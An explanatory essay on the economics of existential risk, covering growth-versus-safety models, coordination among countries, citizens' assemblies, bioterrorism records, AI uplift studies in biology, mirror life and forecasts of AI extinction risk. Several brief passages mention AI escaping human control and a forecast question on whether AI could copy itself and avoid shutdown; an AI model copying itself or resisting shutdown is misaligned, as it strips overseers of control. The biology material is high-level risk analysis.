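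The result depends on $\gamma$ being above 1. If it is 1 or lower, extra consumption stays so attractive that people never spend enough on safety, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Macroeconomic estimates of $\gamma$ tend to be above 1, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that models in which societies come to put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with data. But spending to reduce extinction risk may not rise with wealth as other safety spending does, because most of the benefit goes to others, whereas people who buy a safer car or vote for cleaner local air get much of the benefit themselves.

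### When speed itself is dangerous

The formula above assumes that danger comes from having a technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk. Danger may also come from developing new technologies, which they call transition risk. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the same experiments in half the time leaves the total risk unchanged, but if haste makes each experiment more dangerous, faster progress raises the total.

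Suppose that a dangerous period lasts 50 years at normal speed, and that doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk from experiments. The safest speed then depends on where most of the danger comes from:

| Speed of progress | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe if existing technology adds 1% a year and experiments 0.25% at normal speed | Chance if those two figures are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
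| Half | 100 years | 65% | 39% |
| Normal | 50 years | 46% | 46% |
| Double | 25 years | 39% | 65% |
| Four times | 12.5 years | 46% | 87% |

People should double their speed in the first case and halve it in the second. Someone who worries mainly about existing nuclear weapons may therefore favour faster progress, while someone who worries mainly about building superintelligence may favour slower, even if both accept the same model.

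Safety spending can strengthen the case for running experiments faster. When experiments happen closer together, a society has more reason to spend on safety, and a measure such as monitoring wastewater for new viruses covers all of them at once. The benefit is smaller for precautions that every laboratory has to buy separately.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a newer version of the paper, that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Their model gives a stronger argument against stopping growth forever than against pausing it, though some readers have taken the conclusion as a case against any delay. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, says of risk that "it is outrun". At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. A ten-year pause at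 that rate would add about one percentage point of risk, so it would be worthwhile if people used the time to reduce later risks by more than that.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works out when such a delay is worthwhile for AI. Its figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI at 75% if development continues at full speed for 18 months. In one plan, a company first uses all its computing power for safety research and then resumes development, delaying progress by no more than a year. This cuts the risk to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet its limits on risk and delay. Customers lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get over five years. If safety research is less productive, the plan cannot meet both limits, and nobody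 has measured how productive it is.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also study faster progress in every technology at once, so their model doesn't show that faster AI development in particular would be safer. They accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything, which is close to Buterin's view.

### Who chooses safety for everyone

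In the model, a single planner sets the level of safety for the whole world. Real countries choose separately, and each gains only part of the benefit of its own restraint. If 25 equal countries each set their own safety spending, and the yearly risk depended on the average, then with the simulation's values they would start spending over a century later than the planner. By then the yearly risk would have reached at least 1.5%, and the odds of a catastrophe during the extra wait would have been roughly even.

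Rivalry could increase the risk of extinction. A critic of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of the model, objected that fear of conquest can make countries spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise warns that a lack of coordination could stop people from spending enough on safety to reduce the risk.

One reply is that wealth can weaken the motive to race. In the draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) finds that if racing makes the contestants richer, they eventually become rich enough to stop. They may still invest less in safety than a planner would, though trust helps. A leader far enough ahead may be able to choose the best level of safety and still win.

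Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy can reverse their result. If safety measures improve on a fixed schedule regardless of how fast technology advances, faster progress can turn a reasonable chance of survival into certain catastrophe. They reply that slowing down reduces the total risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. They also say that their paper is not an argument against regulation, because growth helps largely by making people willing to accept strict rules sooner. On this view, growth makes safety easier to afford, but countries still have to agree on how to share the cost.

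### Letting more people decide

Even a planner who could act for the whole world would have to know which risks people were willing to take. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a small group of experts should not decide this for everyone. They object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they consider the most influential in the study of existential risk. Its best-known definition of existential risk covers any permanent failure to reach advanced technology. Under this definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair life without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

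Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree. The approach draws on total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total wellbeing. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers accepted even the broader view that consequences alone make actions right or wrong. Cremer and Kemp would study what could cause extinction separately from the question of which future is best.

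The choice of definition affects policy. People who see permanent stagnation as a catastrophe have a reason to keep developing dangerous technology, while those who only want to avoid extinction may prefer to ban it. Cremer and Kemp complain that researchers rarely take bans seriously, a position that sets them apart from the liberals who want faster progress.

Cremer and Kemp also worry that the response to a danger can itself do great harm. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The threat of sudden nuclear war led it to give the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after accounting for each disaster's size and severity. The powers may not have caused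 the additional deaths, since the countries may have differed in other ways.

They call mass surveillance Bostrom's preferred solution, which overstates his position, but a frightened government might ignore his reservations.

Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to debate proposals for reducing extinction risk, and a wider public to approve them. They cite research by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups solved problems better than less diverse groups of more able people. When experts vote, they may all rely on the same faulty safety study. People with different backgrounds may be more likely to question the study, though not if they get all their information from those experts.

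### What the public might choose

The evidence Cremer and Kemp cite suggests that the public is often more cautious than its government. In surveys, people show little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action against climate catastrophe. Their concern often grows when they study a problem together. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended laws against ecocide (the severe destruction of nature) and changes across the economy.

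This evidence is indirect, because a person who supports action on climate change may not want to limit research on viruses or AI. The public can also be too cautious. Many experts think people overestimate the dangers of nuclear power and genetically modified crops, so an assembly might ban useful research that is quite safe.

Voters in an election have little reason to study such questions, but members of an assembly have much more. In an evenly divided assembly of 101 people, each member has about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote, compared with 1 in 8 million for the voter in the earlier example. Members can also question experts before they vote.

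Deliberation may be too slow in an emergency. Bostrom imagines a discovery that gives governments only hours or days to respond, and in Gan's scenario AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months. But citizens could decide in advance which experiments need permission and what officials may do in a crisis. If dangerous work has to wait for approval, a slow decision delays its benefits without exposing anyone to the risk.

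That protection ends at the border, since researchers in other countries may not have to wait. Cremer and Kemp suggest assemblies of citizens from around the world. These could show governments what people want but could not force a government to stop a project it believed was safe.

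## Could a single actor really do it?

The choice between these remedies depends partly on how many people, companies or governments someone would have to stop. Michael Huemer's argument for surveillance assumes that one person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply, while Robin Hanson's and Gabriel Weil's liability rules assume an owner whom victims can find and sue. So far no terrorist has come close to killing everyone, and the actors that seem closest to being able to are large institutions.

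### Killing many people and killing everyone

A disease that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million people alive, roughly the population of Germany. The survivors would be unusually hard to reach, since many would live in remote places or avoid all contact with strangers. An attacker could therefore kill 15% of the world's population, which Bostrom counts as devastating civilisation, without coming close to causing extinction. Evidence that someone could kill millions doesn't show that he could kill everyone.

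FJehn describes a model by Sandberg and Nelson in which a biological attacker has to find a method, test it, avoid capture and expand to a global scale. Each step is harder for people with fewer resources. Suppose there are seven steps, and a lone attacker has a 10% chance of completing each one. His chance of completing all seven is 1 in 10 million, and the chance that at least one of 10,000 such attackers succeeds is about 1 in 1,000. A state laboratory with an 80% chance at each step would have a 21% chance of completing all seven.

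The people who run state laboratories rarely want everyone dead, however. Kallenborn and Ackerman, whose work FJehn also discusses, searched for groups with both the wish and the ability to destroy the world and found none. A ruthless person who gained control of a state could have both, which is one reason to worry about who runs powerful institutions as well as about lone attackers.

### The record of biological attacks

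Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, searched a global terrorism database for attacks with biological agents. They found 33 between 1970 and 2019, which killed 9 people and injured 806. These made up 0.02% of all attacks in the database.

Other counts differ because researchers disagree about what to include. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* lists 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. The only fatal one was the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people. Many of the events in such lists are hoaxes or threats.

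The low death toll is reassuring about ordinary terrorists, but 33 attacks are too few to rule out a rare catastrophe. If each had carried a 5% chance of starting a deadly pandemic, there would still have been an 18% chance that none did. The real chance was surely far lower, because hardly any of these attackers were trying to start a pandemic. For the same reason, the record is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker who was trying could achieve. It also leaves out the much larger weapons programmes that states have run.

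### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier made the most extensive attempt at biological weapons by any known private group. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by then and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in virology. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult sprayed large amounts of material around Tokyo, apparently without making anyone ill. Some members accidentally exposed themselves and also stayed well.

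The cult most likely failed because it never had a dangerous organism, but Bleek thinks it would probably have failed at several later stages too. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study based on interviews with cult members, said such work requires a "hands-on feel." The cult's leader instead concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

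Bleek finds the case of Aum both reassuring and worrying, because the cult was often careless and a more competent group might do better. Aum is also a less clear example of a group that wanted extinction than people often suppose. It came to believe that it should hasten the apocalypse, but FJehn cites interviews by Mark Juergensmeyer in which members expected to survive it and then hold power in Japan.

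### Whether AI makes up for missing skill

If practical knowledge was what Aum lacked, AI might now supply it. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic worries that AI will give malicious but otherwise average people abilities they have so far lacked. The evidence for this is much stronger for computer work than for laboratory work.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, a British government institute that tests AI, found that by late 2025 models were up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

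Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether beginners could use such abilities in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments a range of difficult problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had ample time, so the comparison may favour the beginners. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one virology test, experts averaged 22%, beginners with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61%, so the beginners were evidently not getting the best out of the AI.

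A trial in a real laboratory gave a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 beginners into two groups. For eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks resembling those needed to produce a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had leading AI models with some of their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

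So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success slightly less likely, but it probably didn't provide a huge benefit.

That result applies to models from mid-2025, which are now out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that many who failed at one task had followed a plan that could not have worked, often after bad advice from the AI. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might well find a larger effect.

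The British institute is already more worried. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virus experiment, and that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hong and colleagues, because writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, and the success of some novices with AI doesn't show that they succeeded because of it.

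Current models are still weak at choosing experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects, each stopped at a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best two agents met only about 41% of the criteria for a good choice. But a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge, so better training might close much of the gap.

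In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera argues that better advice would leave most of the obstacles in place. An attacker with a 50% chance at each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing them all, and Olvera thinks AI helps substantially with only the first. If AI made that step certain, the overall chance would double to 1.6%. If it raised the chance at every step from 50% to 75%, the overall chance would be 13%. In the laboratory trial, the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues monitored, which is some evidence for a small improvement across many steps. The chance also rises if an attacker can keep retrying a failed step, as Aum did for years.

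These studies support the worry that more people may become able to cause a serious outbreak, but none of them tested whether anyone could make something that would kill everyone.

### Mirror life

Biologists have identified a danger that might go much further. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to create mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* against making bacteria from the opposite forms. Such "mirror" bacteria might escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The scientists feared lethal infections across many species.

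Nobody can make a mirror bacterium today. The scientists thought doing so was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances, which puts it far beyond a lone attacker or a group like Aum. But bacteria reproduce, so if even one laboratory succeeded and its bacteria escaped, they might endanger everyone. The danger is uncertain because nobody can study an organism that doesn't exist, and the scientists want to prevent anyone from making one to find out.

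### Who can build the most capable AI

Very few companies can build the most powerful AI models, because training one takes enormous amounts of computing power and electricity. FJehn names OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and Google and Meta clearly belong on the list too. Including the other Chinese companies close behind, there are probably fewer than 20.

Others catch up quickly, however. Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company only about six months behind. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test with a harmless question about diagnosing infections. A molecular biologist gave 85% to the best answers from two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 75% to the answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The test shows that a refusal by one company may not keep information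 from a determined user, though one question and one grader can't establish that the Chinese models are better at biology.

Both Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. To prevent a new system from escaping human control, governments mainly have to restrain the few developers able to build it. But if a model can help attackers and its developer has released it for download, governments have to worry about everyone who can run it.

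The number of possible builders will also grow. If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold each year, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years and $17,000 in ten, at constant prices. Thousands of companies could afford $4 million, and many millions of people could afford $17,000. Controls that apply only to today's developers would therefore only delay the spread of such systems.

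AI agents could eventually become actors themselves. There is no public evidence that one has started a biological weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

### A million people with the means

In John Sotos's model of how long civilisation lasts, doubling the number of actors able to end it halves the median survival time. Sotos puts that number at about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia because of their nuclear weapons. He then imagines a future in which hospitals routinely use genetically engineered treatments and about a million staff worldwide have skills they could use for destruction.

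Suppose each of the million has a one in a billion chance per year of ending civilisation, whether by accident or on purpose. The median survival time would be 700 years, with a 1% chance that civilisation ends within the first ten. If the yearly chance were one in 10 million instead, the median would be seven years. For a median of 1,000 years, the actors would have to be at least this reliable:

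| Actors able to end civilisation | Highest yearly chance that each can have |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2,900 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 1.4 billion |

Sotos bases his concern about large numbers on a count of scientific authors. Over eight years, more than 1.5 million people published papers on genetic techniques, and almost 180,000 of them published at least five. He accepts that far fewer actually engineer organisms. He defines the end of civilisation as losing the ability to communicate with other stars, which many people might survive.

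The weakest assumption is that every attempt succeeds. Aum tried repeatedly and apparently harmed nobody with its biological weapons. If only one attempt in 1,000 worked, the median in the main example would rise from 700 years to 700,000. Sotos answers that a remedy would have to reach people before the disease took hold, and that each new kind of attack might need a different remedy. These are good reasons to doubt that defences would always work, but they don't justify assuming that defences always fail or that attackers never make mistakes.

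### Whether people can see the danger coming

How many people get the means to end civilisation may depend on what researchers choose to invent. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor treats invention as essentially random. Engineers develop and test technologies in steps, each building on earlier ones, so he thinks researchers could map which inventions lead to which others. They could then identify the technologies that would destroy civilisation, the black balls in Bostrom's urn, and choose not to develop them.

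His analogy is a broken-down car. A driver who knows nothing about engines might despair at its thousands of parts, but a good mechanic needs to know only roughly how they fit together and which ones tend to fail. A rough map of technology might similarly show which lines of research deserve caution.

Critics could reply that technology is too complex to map, and that the inventions nobody has predicted are probably the ones least connected to existing knowledge. Ćirković answers with famous cases of people wrongly calling something impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. These examples show that mapping might be easier than it looks, but also that even experts are bad at predicting technology, which the map would require them to do.

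Mirror life is better evidence for his view, because scientists recognised the danger many years before anyone could create it. The accidental mousepox result in Australia is evidence against it, since the researchers were only trying to control pests. Foresight probably works better for large, deliberate projects than for surprises. A detailed map of dangerous inventions would also help anyone trying to find them, and it would not restrain a government or company that disagreed with it.

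### Remedies for a few actors or for many

When only a few institutions can cause a disaster, governments can license and inspect them, and courts can make them pay for near misses. This approach is suited to the developers of the most powerful AI, and would be to any private laboratory that came close to making mirror bacteria. Liability does little to restrain states, so state projects would need treaties.

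Neither licensing nor liability would work well against thousands of capable individuals. A person planning mass murder won't apply for a licence, and the threat of damages won't deter someone who expects to die. That leaves policing and defences such as clean air and vaccines.

Governments can sometimes guard against many possible attackers by regulating a few suppliers. A Science article listed by Homeland Security News Wire reports that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which put the burden on suppliers instead of on every biologist. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will work on medicines and vaccines as well as on stopping AI from helping to build weapons. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million.

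Harsher policing could create some of the attackers it is meant to stop. Ćirković calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the people who would destroy civilisation. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, but if constant surveillance doubled the number of willing attackers from 8,000 to 16,000, a system that caught 99.9% of them would miss 16 instead of eight.

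Ordinary policing might have been enough to stop Aum. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings. Police collected samples of the material the cult had been spraying, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

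## Can the risk be given a price?

Before governments could charge AI developers or virus laboratories for the danger they create, someone would have to quantify it. The examples so far use assumed values for the chance of extinction and the size of the loss. Forecasters have tried to estimate the real chance, and economists the real loss.

### What forecasters expect

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, is probably the most careful attempt to estimate the chance of extinction. It included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. According to Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons, with prizes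 for good ones. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts, so they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, much as Trout's Bayesian Truth Serum would.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |
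| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

These are medians, and individual answers varied far more. Excluding seven people who put the chance of extinction from AI at zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the tournament, warns that researchers don't really know how to elicit such forecasts.

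Among the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers, the median estimate of extinction risk from AI was 0.09% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. This is at most a weak reason to trust the lower figures, because only five AI experts were in this group, and superforecasters beat experts at this task only because they were better at predicting one another.

Early results haven't shown which group to believe. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, the experts more so. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate individuals were about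 as worried about extinction as the rest.

Pessimists can be good at short-term forecasts too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. The group's median forecasts of how AI would do in 2025 on tests related to AI research were mostly right.

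### What AI researchers expect

The best-known survey has far more participants but asked much less of them. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Random groups answered different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

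| Cause of the disaster | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the last row should not be higher than the first. The wording of the questions evidently changed the answers. The figures also include futures in which people survive but lose all power, so they can't be compared directly with the tournament's 3% and 0.38%.

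Only 15% of the people contacted took part, which is normal for a survey of this size but could bias the results if worried researchers were more willing to reply. Average estimates can vary greatly depending on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 50.5% among people attending a Harvard event on the subject, compared with 16.2% among researchers asked nearly the same question.

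AI researchers aren't necessarily good at forecasting AI either. In 2023 they expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. By September 2026, people were using it to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

### Newer estimates

More recent forecasts don't clearly converge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on an expert panel from May and June 2026. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert sees a 2% chance that it will cause a disaster killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the chance is 10%. These forecasts were not for extinction, but the experts in the 2022 tournament thought extinction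 was a quarter as likely as a disaster of that size. By the same ratio, the chance of extinction would be about 0.5% with slow progress and 2.5% with fast progress.

Some people inside the industry give much higher figures over much shorter periods. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, as calling 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

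Researchers' views on policy may have changed more than their estimates of the risk. In the 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys had different questions and participants, so some of the apparent change may not be real.

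### Why discussion did not close the gap

The tournament's organisers expected people to learn from one another, but in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side persuaded the other much in four months. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Those most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones, and overestimated how worried others were.

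The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later, smaller and more intensive project in which 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

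The worried group and the sceptics both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

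The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close the gap by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point. A regulator who waited until 2030 for the evidence would therefore probably face almost the same disagreement.

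Over a thousand years, the two sides were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40%. But this doesn't help much in setting a yearly charge, because the sceptics spread their 30% over the whole period. That averages about 0.03% a year, and it includes disasters far short of extinction.

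### What a regulator could do with two answers

Suppose a regulator thinks the two groups' estimates, 0.12% and 20%, are equally likely to be right. Their ordinary average is about 10%. Forecasters often use the geometric mean instead, which is about 1.5%, because it stops one high number from dominating. The choice between these two defensible averages changes the charge more than sixfold.

If the regulator considers both answers equally likely, a charge equal to expected harm should use their ordinary average. Both sides will think that charge is wrong. If the sceptics are right, developers would pay more than 80 times what they should, and if the worried group is right, developers would pay half. Using the sceptics' figure would protect developers from overpaying, but if the worried group were right, developers would pay less than a hundredth of the expected harm.

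A regulator can reward safer work without knowing the true level of risk, because it only needs to compare one project with another. A developer that halves its risk should have its bill halved, whether the bill was $1 billion or $100 billion. The level of risk still matters because it determines whether a project goes ahead.

### The case against using such numbers

Some critics think these estimates are too unreliable to use at all. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim, which they can't do with a forecast of extinction while anyone is still alive. A commenter on *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, Soares's LessWrong essay, argues that there is no objective figure for a contract to use if probabilities measure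 personal uncertainty, and no data if they measure how often something happens.

Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who believe in forecasting, warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting contests suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw examples of very unlikely events gave much lower figures.

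The usual reply, which Weil makes about juries, is that every policy relies on some estimate, even a policy of charging nothing. A better reply is that some decisions need only a very rough estimate. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion a year and each life is valued at $1 million. The programme is then worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of extinction by more than 1 in 800,000. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, so the programme would have to remove only 2.5% of the risk. By the experts' estimate, it would have to remove only 0.3% of the risk.

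Despite their disagreement, both groups would therefore support the programme if it worked even slightly. That argument fails if even the superforecasters' estimate is a thousand times too high, since removing the entire risk would then be worth only about $400 million a year. A regulator also couldn't use the argument to work out what to charge a particular company.

### Why markets do not reveal the number

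For most risks, a regulator could look at betting odds or insurance prices. But someone who bets on extinction can't collect if they win, so the odds don't reflect what people really think. One way around this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017, Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030.

But this bet is also a loan, at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed from a bank at 2%, that would have been a better deal, however sure he was that the world would end, because he would have owed less if it survived and nothing if it didn't.

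Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* argues that a bank would be willing to design an end-of-the-world trade for a rich enough customer, such as a bond with separate layers for AI misuse, biological disaster and the collapse of society. The prices of the first layers could give some information about the risk of smaller disasters. The price of the last would mean little, because the customer would have no use for the payout.

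#### Interest rates

Interest rates might still contain some information, because anyone who expects the world to end has less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish developed this idea in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, starting from a standard formula for the interest rate after inflation:

$$r = \rho + \delta + \gamma g.$$

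Here $\rho$ measures people's impatience, $\delta$ is the yearly chance of extinction, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption, and $\gamma$ again measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If the yearly risk rises by one percentage point, so does the interest rate. Faster growth also raises it, since people who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save. Low long-term rates would therefore be evidence that investors expect neither extinction nor an AI boom soon. Chow and his colleagues read the market this way when they first published the argument in 2023.

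Only large risks would noticeably affect interest rates. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, which would add about a percentage point to interest rates if everyone believed it. The experts' estimate of 3% by 2100 would add only about 0.04 points, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would add about 0.005. Ordinary news moves bond yields by more than either amount in a day, so interest rates can't show which group is right.

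Investors may also be wrong. Normally, someone who spots a wrong price can make money by correcting it. But an investor who correctly foresees extinction will profit only if others come to agree while there is still time to spend the money.

In a later paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how American bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields usually fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes, including both extinction and enormous abundance, less likely. Yields should have risen if the releases had made investors more afraid of extinction. But a yield reflects investors' hopes as well as their fears, so even this test can't isolate a price for extinction.

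### Putting a value on the loss

The price also depends on the value placed on the lives lost. Economists value small risks of death by what people give up to avoid them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. This amount is called the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use figures somewhat above $10 million. Average income worldwide is less than a sixth of the American level, so a global average of $1 million to $2 million per statistical life is plausible. The $1 million used in the earlier examples is therefore slightly low.

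The method is less reliable for large risks. The same arithmetic implies that an American would pay $1 million to remove a 10% chance of death, but most Americans don't have $1 million. The method also treats extinction as 8 billion separate deaths, although people may care about humanity's survival as well as their own.

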